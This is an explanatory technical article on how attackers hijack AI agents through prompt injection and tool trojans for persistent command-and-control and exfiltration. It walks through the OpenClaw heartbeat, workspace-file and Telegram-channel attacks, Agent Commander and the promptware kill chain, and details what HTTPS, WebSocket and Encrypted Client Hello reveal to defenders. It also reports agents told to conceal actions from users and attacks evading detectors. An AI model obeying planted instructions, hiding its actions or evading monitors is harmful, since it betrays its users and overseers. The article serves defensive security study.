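# Command-and-control and continuous data exfiltration by AI agents over HTTPS and WebSocket

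## AI agents, their outbound traffic and the meaning of command and control

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools, such as a shell, a web browser or an email account, without a person approving each step. Agents write software, book travel, answer mail and look after servers, and nearly all of that work involves sending requests over the internet. An attacker who gains control of an agent can send it instructions and receive stolen documents, passwords or messages through what looks like ordinary web traffic.

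Command and control, or C2, is how an attacker sends instructions to a compromised system and gets results back. Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system. Both terms and most of the methods come from conventional network security. The new part is the agent at the victim's end, which changes what a defender can treat as suspicious.

### The agent loop and the connections it makes

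*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The paper examines OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that appeared in November 2025, and three similar agents. It describes the loop in enough detail to follow a single task through it.

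Suppose a user sends an AI agent a message from a phone, asking it to find the email with the conference dates, look up trains for those days and put the best one in the user's calendar. The message arrives through a gateway, which controls who may talk to the agent. This event triggers the runtime, the program around the model. The runtime builds a prompt from the request, the recent conversation, whatever it has stored about the user and a description of each available tool, and sends it to the model. The model returns structured text that names a tool and its arguments, in this case a mailbox search. The runtime runs the search, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the list back to the model, which then outputs a call to fetch a page of train times. This loop continues until the model signals that it has finished or the runtime reaches its step limit.

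If the model runs on a provider's servers, as it usually does, this small errand produces a surprising number of outbound connections:

- The gateway keeps in touch with the chat service through which the user writes.
- The runtime calls the model provider's API, the interface through which programs use an online service, once for every turn of the loop. Each call typically carries the accumulated list, so the text of the email travels to the provider too, and the uploads grow as the task goes on.
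- The mail and calendar tools log in to the user's accounts with stored credentials.
- The browsing tool contacts railway sites, and perhaps a search engine first. Nobody chose these addresses in advance. The model picked them while it worked.
- Scheduled triggers can start the loop with no user present. Pirch and colleagues list timed jobs and "heartbeats" among the events an agent waits for, and these may set off any of the connections above at regular times.

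Egress is network traffic that leaves a machine or an organisation. Organisations often control it with an allowlist, which is a list of permitted destinations, and block everything else. A payroll server that connects to a bank and a tax office needs only a short list that rarely changes. An AI agent with a general instruction to look things up needs either a very long list or a narrower task.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) adds further destinations. Anthropic introduced it in November 2024 as a common standard for agents to find and call outside tools. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) explain in *MCP-38* that a program offering tools over MCP may run on the same machine as the agent or elsewhere on the internet. When the agent connects, the program registers its tools with a description of each in ordinary prose, which the model uses to decide which tool to call and when. The protocol does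 not validate these descriptions, and they are not visible to most monitoring systems.

### What command and control involves

MITRE, which maintains ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of attackers' techniques, describes command and control (C2) as the ways adversaries communicate with systems they control inside a victim's network. It adds that they commonly try to mimic normal traffic. The compromised machine usually opens the connection, because firewalls tend to block connections that start outside the network and allow those that start inside. It connects at intervals to check for instructions, which is called a check-in or beacon. If there are none, it stops communicating until the next check-in.

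C2 and exfiltration often occur together, but either can happen alone. If someone tricks an agent into emailing one file to a stranger, the agent has leaked data, but nobody controls it afterwards. An agent that checks in with an attacker daily and never receives an order has leaked little, but the attacker can still give it orders later.

Attackers often get into an agent through prompt injection, which is text in a page, email or file that the agent reads and then obeys as if its user had written it. In the train example, the text could be in the conference email or on a railway site. Prompt injection works because the model receives instructions and data in one stream. Pirch and colleagues found that all four of their agents put trusted and untrusted data into a shared context, and Shen and colleagues hold that a model cannot reliably tell retrieved data from commands. Agents come with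 written safety rules against this, but those rules are also only text in the prompt, and Pirch and colleagues point out that later text can override them.

### What makes an agent exposed, and what makes an attack last

An agent is at serious risk when it combines access to private data, exposure to content that outsiders can write, and a way to communicate outward. Willison has called this combination the "lethal trifecta". Shen and colleagues describe a case with all three. Early in 2025, attackers contributed malicious files to public repositories on GitHub, the code-hosting site. A developer's assistant, which could read repositories through an MCP tool, processed one of the files. The file's text redirected the assistant to a second tool, through which sensitive data left the developer's private repositories. The theft depended on the assistant having both access to those repositories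 and a tool that could send data out.

These conditions can overlap. A browsing tool can supply both untrusted content and a way to send data out, because requesting a web page also sends a message to whoever runs the site. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over C2 Channel* (2017) lists Bisonal, malware that adds stolen data to the address it requests. An attacker who only wants a foothold doesn't need private data, since fetching instructions and acting on them requires only untrusted content and outbound access.

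"Untrusted content" has to include untrusted code. A tool trojan is a tool that does its stated job while hidden code does something malicious. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a companion to ATT&CK for attacks on AI systems, gives the example of an email tool that sends the user's message and blind-copies an outsider. The model does not have to read or obey any malicious instructions, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would leak the mail.

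An injected instruction normally disappears with the conversation that contained it, but memory that persists between sessions can make an attack last. Pirch and colleagues explain that at each new event, the runtime pulls relevant long-term memory and the files that define the agent's identity into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of everything the model reads. If injected text leads the agent to write a line into long-term memory, the runtime may present that line to the model again a week later, among the owner's preferences. If the agent also has a scheduled trigger, it can act on the line while nobody is using it.

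Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer demonstrated such persistence on OpenClaw in February 2026. According to the summary in PromptRiskDB's *AI Agent*, a web page caused the agent to run a script that planted instructions in its future system prompts. MITRE advises operators to record the source of every memory update, keep known good versions they can restore, and watch for repeated updates that the agent wrote itself.

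### The techniques in MITRE's catalogues

ATT&CK gives every technique a number, and defenders use the numbers in alerts and incident reports. Six of the techniques describe traffic on a long-lived channel over the web.

The basic technique is Web Protocols (T1071.001), in MITRE's *Application Layer Protocol* (2020). Attackers put commands, and often their results, inside web traffic so that the channel blends in with existing traffic. The current wording, from September 2026, names both HTTP/S and WebSocket, a protocol that turns one web request into a lasting two-way connection. Most of the listed examples use plain HTTP or HTTPS, though malware such as KEYPLUG, LIGHTRAIL and BRICKSTORM uses WebSocket.

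MITRE's *Web Service* (T1102, 2017) concerns the destination of the traffic. The attacker relays data through a legitimate service such as Dropbox or Google Drive, which provides good cover because machines on the network were probably contacting that service before the attack began.

In Exfiltration Over C2 Channel (T1041), stolen data leaves over the same channel and protocol that carry the commands. The defender therefore has one connection to find instead of two, but the contents are harder to judge because a stolen file and the harmless result of a command can look much alike under encryption. MITRE's countermeasures include data loss prevention, software that looks for sensitive material in outgoing traffic, but MITRE credits it only with blocking such material on unencrypted protocols. A defender would have to decrypt HTTPS traffic first.

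MITRE classifies exfiltration by a script, with no operator at the keyboard, as Automated Exfiltration (T1020). A typical example in MITRE's *Automated Exfiltration* (2017) is Rover, malware that searches a computer's drives for specified file types and sends what it finds every 60 minutes. MITRE says the technique "cannot be easily mitigated with preventive controls" because it abuses ordinary features of the system.

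The remaining two entries cover the timing and size of transfers. Scheduled Transfer, T1029, covers data sent only at certain hours or intervals. According to MITRE's *Scheduled Transfer* (2017), the malware ShadowPad has sent data back every eight hours, while ComRAT is active only during local business hours. Data Transfer Size Limits, T1030, covers attackers who send data in fixed-size pieces or keep each transfer below the size that would raise an alert. According to MITRE's *Data Transfer Size Limits* (2017), the Russian group APT28 split archives of stolen files into pieces smaller than 1 MB. An alarm triggered only by a single very large upload would miss both techniques.

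Shen and colleagues object that ATT&CK works at the level of files, processes and network connections, and cannot express an attack that happens in the text a model reads. That is a fair objection for prompt injection, but it matters less for outbound traffic, where the network connection is what a defender needs to describe. However, ATT&CK has no way to record why the agent made the connection.

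MITRE added the entry "AI Agent" (AML.T0108) to ATLAS on 30 January 2026 and last revised it on 27 May. It covers attackers who abuse an agent already present on the victim's system for command and control. The attacker changes the agent's behaviour through prompt injection, then uses its tools to fetch further commands and carry them out. The attacker keeps control by altering the agent's configuration or poisoning its context, and may tell the agent not to report its actions to the user.

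MITRE rates the technique "Demonstrated", one step below "Realized", the label for techniques that attackers have used in real incidents. A neighbouring entry, AML.T0096, "AI Service API", is rated "Realized". It covers commands sent within the normal traffic of an AI service, a method that conventional malware can use on a machine with no agent. The phrase "C2 through AI" may therefore refer to quite different things in two incident reports.

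The catalogues cover defence in less detail. The *AI Agent* page in D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of countermeasures, repeats the definition but does not yet list any digital artifacts, the files, processes and kinds of traffic that D3FEND uses to connect an attack to the defences against it.

### How an agent differs from an ordinary infected computer

An attacker who breaks into an office computer usually has to install malware, hunt for passwords and hide traffic that the machine would not normally produce. An AI agent already has much of what the attacker needs. Pirch and colleagues note that OpenClaw needs API keys, credentials for the user's accounts and local files to do its work. It also has a shell, a set of tools and a reason to contact sites that nobody on the network has visited before.

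Some standard detection advice is less reliable for AI agents. For the Web Service technique, MITRE suggests looking for uncommon processes that connect to web services, and for command-line tools, agents or scripts that call Slack or Dropbox in an unusual context. For automated exfiltration, it suggests looking for background processes that transmit data periodically. An uncompromised agent may do all of these things in normal use. These signs are still useful evidence, but a defender needs to know what the particular agent normally does before giving them much weight.

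An agent is in some ways less useful to an attacker than malware. Malware runs the same code every time, whereas Pirch and colleagues observe that one skill, a written recipe for a task, can lead to different tool calls depending on the context and the model. The effects of an attacker's injected text can vary in the same way. In its ATLAS entry on attackers who launch their own agents, MITRE writes that an agent's freedom to decide "represents a loss of control for the adversary". The runtime's list of messages also records each tool call and its result. If the list is stored where the agent cannot alter it, it provides a fuller record than most infected office computers leave behind.

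## How HTTPS and WebSocket connections work and what an observer can see

A defender who cannot read an agent's own records has to judge its connections from outside, usually at a firewall or a proxy (a server that passes on other machines' traffic). What the defender can learn depends on which parts of a connection the encryption covers. HTTPS and secure WebSocket connections both use TLS, the web's standard encryption protocol, and start the same way. They differ mainly in how long they last and when each side can send data.

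The rules come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards as numbered documents known as RFCs.

### An HTTPS request, step by step

The AI agent that was looking up trains to a conference needs its browsing tool to fetch a page of departure times from a railway site.

1. The tool looks up the site's name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns a numerical IP address. Traditional DNS queries travel unencrypted, so anyone on the path can read the name. Encrypted DNS hides the query from everyone except the DNS server that answers it.
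2. The agent's machine opens a TCP connection to that address, normally on port 443. The two machines exchange three short packets, after which they have a reliable two-way stream of bytes. Every packet shows both IP addresses.
3. The two sides carry out the TLS handshake, in which they agree on encryption keys and the server proves its identity.
4. The tool sends the HTTP request: a method such as GET or POST, the path of the page, some headers and, for an upload, a body.
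5. The server returns a status code, its own headers and the page. The connection then closes or stays open for further requests.

TLS encrypts all of steps 4 and 5, but only part of step 3. Rescorla's *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* divides the handshake into three phases. In the first, the key exchange, the client sends a ClientHello, which contains a random number, the TLS versions and ciphers it supports and, usually, its half of a key exchange. The server answers with a ServerHello containing its choices and its own half. Both sides can now compute the same secret keys, but an eavesdropper who saw both messages cannot. In the second phase, the server sends its remaining settings. In the third, authentication, it sends its certificate, a signature proving that it holds the matching private key, and a Finished message that confirms nobody has altered the handshake.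 The client checks these and returns its own Finished message.

TLS 1.3 encrypts everything after the ServerHello, including the certificate, which TLS 1.2 sent in the clear and monitoring tools used to read. The most useful item still unencrypted is the server name indication (SNI), the host name that the client puts in its ClientHello so that a machine hosting many sites can select the right one. A firewall can therefore see that the agent contacted the railway site, but not which page it requested or what it sent. If malware such as Bisonal puts stolen data in the address of an HTTPS request, the firewall can see the host name but not the rest of the address.

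A valid certificate is weak evidence that a server is harmless. It shows that the server controls the name in the certificate, and an attacker can get a valid certificate for a domain they register. A server sends no certificate when a returning client resumes with a key from an earlier session.

An observer can also see roughly how much data an encrypted connection carries. Rescorla notes that TLS does not hide the length of the data it transmits, although either side can add padding to obscure it.

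### How a web request becomes a WebSocket

In HTTP, the server can send data only in response to a client's request. A chat server therefore can't deliver a new message until the user's browser sends its next request, so early chat and gaming sites had the browser send requests repeatedly. *The WebSocket Protocol* (Fette and Melnikov, 2011) lists the problems with this approach. The server had to handle several TCP connections per client, every message carried a full set of HTTP headers, and the client had to track which incoming connection belonged to which outgoing one. WebSocket instead uses a single connection on which either side can send at any time.

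A secure WebSocket connection begins with the same name lookup, TCP connection and TLS handshake as any HTTPS request. The client then sends a GET request with headers asking to upgrade to WebSocket, one of which, Sec-WebSocket-Key, contains a random value. To show that it has understood the request, the server joins a fixed string to the key, runs the result through the hash function SHA-1, encodes the hash as text and returns it in a header named Sec-WebSocket-Accept. Fette and Melnikov give these example values:

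| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Key from the client | `dGhlIHNhbXBsZSBub25jZQ==` |
| Fixed string, the same for every connection | `258EAFA5-E914-47DA-95CA-C5AB0DC85B11` |
| Accept value from the server | `s3pPLMBiTxaQ9kYGzzhZRbK+xOo=` |

The server accepts the WebSocket upgrade by replying with status code 101, "Switching Protocols". Any other code means the connection is still ordinary HTTP.

The exchange prevents a WebSocket conversation from starting with a server that did not intend to have one. It does not authenticate the server, because the fixed string is public and any server, including an attacker's, can compute the right answer. The Origin header, which names the site whose script opened the connection, is also limited evidence. Browsers fill it in truthfully, but Fette and Melnikov point out that other programs can put anything there, and many agent tools are not browsers.

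After the 101 reply, both sides send messages made of one or more frames. A frame starts with two bytes that give its type, its length and whether it is the last frame of the message. Longer payloads need extra bytes for the length, and every frame from the client also carries a four-byte masking key. The header sizes are therefore:

| Payload | Header, server to client | Header, client to server |
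|---|---|---|
| Up to 125 bytes | 2 bytes | 6 bytes |
| 126 to 65,535 bytes | 4 bytes | 8 bytes |
| 65,536 bytes or more | 10 bytes | 14 bytes |

A WebSocket frame carrying the word "Hello" is 7 bytes when the server sends it and 11 when the client does. An HTTP request carrying the same word usually needs several hundred bytes of headers.

The client masks its payload by XORing each byte with one of four key bytes, in rotation. In Fette and Melnikov's example, the letter H (hexadecimal 48) is XORed with the key byte 37 and sent as 7f. Masking provides no secrecy because the key is in the same frame, so anyone who can read the frame can reverse it. The client must pick a new, unpredictable key for each frame so that a malicious web page can't choose the exact bytes that appear on the network and use them to confuse a proxy. A defender's search for a known string in the client's raw frames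 will fail, even after decryption, unless the inspection software removes the masking first.

Either side can also send a ping, a small frame that the other side must answer with a pong containing the same data. Pings keep a quiet connection open and test whether the other side still responds, so a WebSocket that carries no messages may still produce small packets at regular intervals. To end the connection, one side sends a close frame, which may include a status code and a reason. The other side answers with its own close frame, and the server closes the TCP connection. If a network fault breaks the connection, the client needs a new handshake to resume.

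A firewall that does not decrypt TLS cannot read the WebSocket upgrade request, the 101 reply or the frame headers, because they are all encrypted. It can detect a long-lived connection with traffic in both directions, but can only infer that the connection uses WebSocket.

Newer versions of HTTP start a WebSocket differently. HTTP/2 carries many exchanges in parallel as separate streams on one TCP connection, so a client cannot convert the whole connection for one exchange. *Bootstrapping WebSockets with HTTP/2* (McManus, 2018) defines a way to open a WebSocket on a single stream. The server announces that it supports the feature, and the client sends a CONNECT request with a protocol field set to "websocket". The two sides do not exchange key and accept values, and the server signals success with status 200 instead of 101. The stream then carries ordinary WebSocket frames. *Bootstrapping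 WebSockets with HTTP/3* (Hamilton, 2022) applies the same mechanism to HTTP/3, which replaces TCP with QUIC, an encrypted transport that runs over UDP.

A rule on a decrypting proxy that looks only for an upgrade header or a 101 reply will miss WebSockets over HTTP/2 or HTTP/3. Detection is harder without decryption, because a WebSocket can share a connection with ordinary page requests, and that connection may open before the WebSocket does and close after it.

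### Polling and lasting connections compared

Check-ins are a form of polling, the repeated requests that WebSocket was designed to replace. A client that polls every *T* seconds makes 86,400/*T* requests a day. An instruction waits at most *T* seconds for the next poll, and *T*/2 seconds on average if it is equally likely to appear at any moment.

| Method | Requests per day | Mean wait for an instruction |
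|---|---|---|
| Poll every 5 seconds | 17,280 | 2.5 seconds |
| Poll every 30 minutes | 48 | 15 minutes |
| WebSocket | 1 handshake | Network delay only |

Polling every 15 minutes is almost useless to an operator who wants to type a command and see the result immediately, but polling every five seconds produces 17,280 requests a day for a defender to notice. WebSocket delivers instructions immediately without repeated requests, but it leaves a connection that may stay open for hours or days.

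Polling and an idle WebSocket also move different amounts of data. If each empty poll and its reply total 1 kilobyte, mostly headers, polling every five seconds would move about 17 megabytes a day, and polling every half hour about 48 kilobytes. If the server on an idle WebSocket sends an empty ping every 30 seconds, each ping and its pong together take 8 bytes, or about 23 kilobytes a day. TLS and TCP overhead adds several times that amount, but the total is still tiny.

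A client can send frequent polls over one open HTTPS connection, so a firewall log may show a single long entry that looks much like a WebSocket. If the client polls every half hour, an idle timeout will usually close the connection between polls. Long polling is an intermediate method in which the server holds each request open until it has something to send. The client gets its answer promptly and then sends another request, so the log shows a series of slow requests at irregular times.

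### Which protocols legitimate agents use

Many agents keep connections open for long periods in normal use, so a lasting connection doesn't stand out by itself. Agents normally call a model provider's API with HTTPS POST requests. When the runtime asks for a streamed answer, the server keeps the response open and sends text as the model produces it, often as server-sent events (SSE), a format for a one-way stream inside an ordinary HTTP response. Some providers also offer a WebSocket for agents that make many calls in a row. Real-time voice services generally use WebSocket or WebRTC, a set of protocols for live audio and video, because audio must flow in both directions at once.

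Browser automation often uses WebSocket too. Many tools control Chrome through its DevTools Protocol, which runs over a WebSocket between the tool and the browser. If both are on the same machine, that connection never reaches the firewall, where only the browser's page loads are visible. If the browser runs at a hosting company, the control connection is egress traffic and may stay open for the whole task. Pages can also open their own WebSockets, for chat windows or live prices, without the agent requesting them.

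The Model Context Protocol (MCP) *Overview* (2026) defines two standard transports, stdio and Streamable HTTP. With stdio, the agent's software starts a tool as a local process and exchanges messages through its input and output streams, so the MCP messages themselves create no network traffic. With Streamable HTTP, the messages travel as web requests. Some papers describe MCP as running over WebSocket, which is misleading because that would require a custom transport. Developers may build one, but a defender who finds an MCP connection over WebSocket can reasonably ask who built it and why.

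The current revision of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, also moved the protocol further from a permanent two-way connection. According to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the client now sends every message as a separate POST request to a single address. The server answers with either one block of data or an SSE stream that ends with the final result, and it cannot start requests itself. If a tool needs the user's confirmation partway through a call, the server returns a result requesting it, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.

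MCP still allows long connections. To receive notice of changes, such as a newly available tool, a client can send a "listen" request. The response stays open, and the specification encourages servers to send an empty comment line now and then to stop intermediaries from closing it. An agent that is working normally may therefore hold a connection open for days while small packets arrive at regular intervals.

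The revision does help defenders by requiring each request to repeat the operation and, for a tool call, the tool's name in HTTP headers. A gateway that can read the decrypted traffic can then log or block particular tools without parsing the message body. A server that processes the body must reject a request whose headers don't match the body. A malicious server may not enforce this rule, though, so a defender who distrusts the server still has to inspect the body.

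A baseline of normal MCP traffic will need to allow for both the older and newer styles until at least mid-2027. In its release announcement, Model Context Protocol (2026) gave developers a year to move off the original transport, which combined HTTP with SSE. Earlier revisions also had sessions and let servers send requests over an open stream.

### What is visible from each position

The table compares three observer positions. The first is on the network without decryption, where the observer might be a firewall or an internet provider. The second is on the network with decryption by TLS interception, in which a proxy that the monitored machine trusts decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again. The third is on the host, where monitoring uses software on the agent's machine and the logs of the agent's runtime.

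| What the defender wants to know | Network, without decryption | Network, with decryption | On the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| IP addresses and ports | Visible | Visible | Visible |
| Server name | Usually visible in the DNS query or ClientHello | Visible | Visible |
| Timing | Packets and connections | Individual requests and frames | Individual requests and, with runtime logs, tool calls |
| Sizes | Approximate amounts in each direction | Exact size of each request, reply and frame | Exact, if the software records them |
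| Duration | The whole connection | Each request or WebSocket, even on a shared connection | Same, if the software records it |
| Path and headers | Hidden | Visible | Visible in application logs |
| Content | Hidden | Visible, unless the sender encrypted it separately | Visible before encryption, if the software captures it |
| Process responsible | Hidden | Hidden, though headers may name a program | Visible |

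The last row is particularly important for agents because an agent, a browser and an update service on the same laptop normally share one IP address, so an observer cannot reliably distinguish their connections in a network log. The User-Agent header names the program that made a request, but the program writes the header itself and can give a false name. An operator who runs the agent in its own virtual machine, with its own IP address, can at least attribute connections to the agent using network data alone.

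Host monitoring provides the most information of any entry in the table, but it is also the easiest for an attacker to interfere with. Someone who controls the agent's shell may be able to stop the monitoring software or edit its logs. Network records contain less information, but they are harder to tamper with from that shell because the firewall that keeps them is a separate machine.

### Encrypted Client Hello

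The table lists the server name as "usually" visible because a recent addition to TLS, Encrypted Client Hello (ECH), can encrypt it. The ECH standard, *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, March 2026), describes the plaintext server name as perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3 still leaves unencrypted.

With ECH, the client prepares two versions of its opening message, the ClientHello. It encrypts the inner version, which contains the real server name, with a public key that the hosting provider has published, usually in DNS. The outer version carries the encrypted inner message and a public name belonging to the provider. If the server can decrypt the inner message, it uses that message to complete the handshake. If it can't, perhaps because the client's key is out of date, it completes the handshake under the public name and may supply a new key. The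 client sends no application data on that connection and can try again with the new key.

An observer still sees the provider's IP address, the public name, and the timing, sizes and duration of the traffic. It also sees the site's real name if the client looked it up through unencrypted DNS. ECH hides which of the provider's sites the client contacted, so its protection depends on how many sites share the same settings, and it gives none if every site has its own.

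Server deployment of ECH is large but comes almost entirely from one company. For *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues scanned 13.4 million domains and found about 1.1 million, or 8.2%, with ECH in February 2025. Cloudflare, which hosts and protects websites, accounted for 99.99% of them. In aggregated Mozilla data for April to September 2025, about one in five Firefox users made at least one ECH connection a day. This is a conservative estimate because the researchers avoided counting anyone twice.

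Cloudflare's dominance makes ECH easy to spot. *ECH Is Done, But Can We Make It Work?* (Ristić, 2026) explains that every ECH connection to a Cloudflare site shows the same public name, `cloudflare-ech.com`, and a firewall can drop any connection that shows it. That would affect many sites, because Hajda and colleagues found that a single configuration under that name often covered more than a million domains. An allowlist that relies on the visible name must accept or refuse them all together. The ECH field in a ClientHello does not by itself show that ECH is in use, since browsers that support ECH also send a dummy version of the field when they are not using it.

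Outside Cloudflare, the visible name can be misleading. Hajda and colleagues found google.com as the public name for eight configurations on Amazon's servers in Tokyo and three on servers of the German company Hetzner in Helsinki. They suggest this may have been done to obscure the destination. A defender can detect this mismatch without decrypting anything, by checking whether the IP address belongs to the organisation that the name suggests.

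An organisation that manages its own machines can also turn ECH off. Rescorla and colleagues mention disabling it by group policy, which works if the client software honours the setting. They also mention intercepting TLS. Ristić adds that an organisation that fully controls its DNS can remove the keys that clients need to start using ECH.

Whether ECH hides the names of the sites an agent visits depends partly on the software behind each tool. Chrome and Firefox support ECH, so a browsing tool that drives one of them may hide these names. Many scripts and command-line programs rely on the encryption library OpenSSL. Ristić reported in April 2026 that OpenSSL had just added ECH support in version 4.0, which would take years to reach most systems. For now, an agent may reveal a site's name when it downloads a page with a script, even if opening the same page in a browser would hide it.

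## How a compromised agent stays in contact with an attacker

An encrypted connection is useful to an attacker only if something on the agent's machine keeps opening it. In the published cases, this is usually either hidden code in one of the agent's tools or the model itself, following instructions that someone has planted in its files. An attacker can also log in to the agent's control interface and give it orders directly.

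### The control cycle

Lasting control takes six stages, each of which can fail.

1. Entry. Text, code or a login from the attacker has to reach the agent, so this stage depends on what the agent accepts from outside. The text need not look suspicious. The Hacker News (2026) describes tests by the security company Varonis of "agent phishing", in which a believable request arrives in an ordinary email. Entry is harder if the software keeps outside data apart from instructions. OpenClaw began doing this for contact names and location labels in version 2026.4.23. They had previously gone straight into the prompt.
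2. Persistence. Something has to outlast the conversation, such as a line in memory, a scheduled task, an installed tool or a registered device. This depends on permission to write to the relevant file or setting, and it fails if someone restores a clean copy.
3. Check-in. The machine has to contact the attacker, which takes a trigger and a route out. A sleeping laptop misses its check-ins, and a firewall that blocks the destination stops them.
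4. Instruction. The reply has to contain an order that the recipient will carry out. Hidden code runs an order exactly as written, but a model has to interpret it and may refuse or do only part of it.
5. Action. The order can achieve only what the agent's tools, passwords and permissions allow. It may fail at a tool that needs the owner's approval.
6. Return of results. Stolen data needs a way out, often the connection that brought the order, and an allowlist may block it. Some attacks skip this stage, since deleting files or making a payment does its damage without any reply.

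A timer can repeat the last four stages indefinitely. OpenClaw's built-in timer, the heartbeat, wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) explains that each heartbeat is a full turn in which the model can call tools. The turn takes place in the same session as the user's conversation, but the chat window does not show the heartbeat prompt or the tool calls. A defender needs the runtime's own records to see them.

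### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain is a list of the stages an attack passes through, which defenders use to decide where to interrupt it. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, apply the idea to prompt injection. They argue that it has grown from a way of manipulating a chatbot's answers into a kind of malware, which they call promptware. Their chain has seven stages:

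| Stage | What happens in promptware |
|---|---|
| Initial access | Injected text enters the model's context |
| Privilege escalation | The text gets the model past its refusals, which is known as jailbreaking |
| Reconnaissance | The text makes the model look for files, tools and other agents within reach |
| Persistence | The text survives in memory or in a document that the agent will retrieve again |
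| Command and control | The agent fetches new instructions from the internet |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or applications |
| Actions on objective | The attacker steals data, moves money or runs code |

Nassi, Schneier and Brodt (2026) posted the first version of their paper on 14 January. It described five attack stages, which did not include reconnaissance or command and control (C2). The revised paper treats C2 as optional, because an attack can do its damage without it. C2 requires that the attack has already achieved persistence and that the application fetches untrusted data from the internet.

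Brodt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. A poisoned email works only when a search happens to retrieve it into the model's context, whereas a poisoned entry in the application's long-term memory influences every later conversation. The memory entry is therefore much more useful to an attacker who wants the agent to check in regularly.

The paper applies the chain to 36 prominent studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three cases from 2023 had persistence, but 12 of the 21 from 2025 and January 2026 did. No attack went beyond five stages. The paper gives the number that reached four or more as at least 15 in one place and at least 21 in another, while its table by period adds up to 22.

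Only two of the 36 cases, an attack on ChatGPT in October 2024 and Reprompt in January 2026, had C2 that worked through prompts. Reprompt made Microsoft Copilot fetch new prompts from an attacker's server, but it fits the definition only loosely because its foothold lasted for one session and the paper describes persistence as surviving across sessions. In several other cases, the injected prompt led the agent to run code that installed ordinary malware, which handled C2 without the model. The evidence for control through prompts was therefore limited at the start of 2026, although the OpenClaw demonstrations added to it within weeks.

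Brodt and colleagues advise defenders to assume that injection will sometimes succeed and to break the chain at a later stage, but they found only three classes of mitigation that apply to C2 and none that apply to reconnaissance. Their definition excludes attacks that do not begin with a prompt, such as tool trojans and takeovers of the control interface, even though these can go through the same control cycle.

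### Steering the model through its own files

In September 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a web page could plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made it leak data persistently. In the October attack, he planted an instruction to keep fetching new commands from a GitHub page, which let him change the commands without another injection. Chatbots at the time acted only when their users wrote to them, so he still had to wait for the next conversation.

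OpenClaw's heartbeat, which runs a list of tasks on a schedule, lets an attacker reach a compromised agent without waiting for the user to prompt it. *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw* (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes a HiddenLayer demonstration in which a user asked the agent to summarise a web page. Text in the page led the agent to run a script without asking the user to approve it. The script added lines to the file that lists the heartbeat's tasks. From then on, the agent checked the researchers' server for new tasks every 30 minutes and carried them out. One task sent the researchers all the API keys and tokens that the user had stored in OpenClaw's plain-text settings.

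The change survived because OpenClaw loads the heartbeat file, along with other workspace files, into the system prompt of each new chat, and the agent can edit these files. McCauley and colleagues compare this to a program that can rewrite its own instructions while running, which secure systems try to prevent. They recommend keeping such files where the agent cannot change them and having the user approve every update.

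The workspace files alone are enough to carry the attack to a new machine. *ZoneClaw* (2026) tests this by letting an injection alter one agent's workspace, then copying only the workspace files into a fresh container with a new OpenClaw process and no chat history. Any effect of the injection on the new agent's behaviour must come from those files. An owner who reinstalls OpenClaw and restores the old workspace could therefore restore the planted instruction too.

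An attacker can also stay in contact by having the agent add a chat channel or a scheduled task. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* describes an attack on an OpenClaw agent connected to a company's Slack and Google accounts. Hidden instructions in a document made the agent add the researchers' Telegram bot as a new chat channel. OpenClaw treated messages from the bot as legitimate orders, and the company could not see the channel. The researchers then had the agent create a scheduled task in Windows that rewrote its identity file every two minutes. Following the new text, the agent would collect further instructions from an outside address, so the researchers would keep control even if the owner removed the Telegram bot.

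This arrangement leaves plenty of evidence on the machine: an unfamiliar account in the agent's settings, a scheduled task the owner did not create, and an identity file that changes 720 times a day. Network monitoring would reveal much less, because connections to Telegram would look normal for an agent that already uses chat services.

In March 2026, Rehberger presented a server built to manage many compromised agents at once. His Embrace The Red blog post *Agent Commander* describes how he took over three kinds of agent with injected text. OpenClaw received the text in an email, and the attack needed no action from its owner. Kimi Claw and NanoClaw received it from a document and a website. In OpenClaw, he used the heartbeat for persistence. NanoClaw has no heartbeat, so he used the injected text to add a scheduled task instead.

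The agents then checked in for instructions, which Rehberger wrote in ordinary English. In one test he asked OpenClaw to open an Outlook inbox, take a screenshot and upload it to his server. The heartbeat suited the attack partly because it can run without messaging the owner. Owners also often run it on a cheaper model to save money, and weaker models are less likely to recognise an attack. He recommends running the heartbeat less often instead of switching to a cheaper model.

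### Whether plain language makes control stronger

Ordinary malware needs commands that fit the computer it is on. An attacker who controls an agent can describe the result they want and let the model find the right files and programs, so the attack takes less skill and less knowledge of the victim. There may also be no malicious program for antivirus software to find.

Plain-language orders can be hard for monitoring software to recognise, especially when the attacker spreads them over several sessions. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) tested detectors on attacks whose individual messages looked harmless. Two detectors, one that judged each session separately and one that read the full log of every session, caught these attacks at roughly half the rate they achieved on an easier set. A third, which kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments, performed well on both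 sets. The test was small, with 54 scenarios in each set, and used detectors from a single model family.

Models do not always follow the attacker's instructions, and Rehberger recorded several such failures with Agent Commander. One OpenClaw agent had been working for him for some time when it identified the planted instruction while summarising its daily notes. Another stopped following its heartbeat instructions, and others sometimes followed them only in part. Claude Opus 4.6 caught more of his attacks than other models did, though he found reliable ways around it after some testing. He did not publish success rates.

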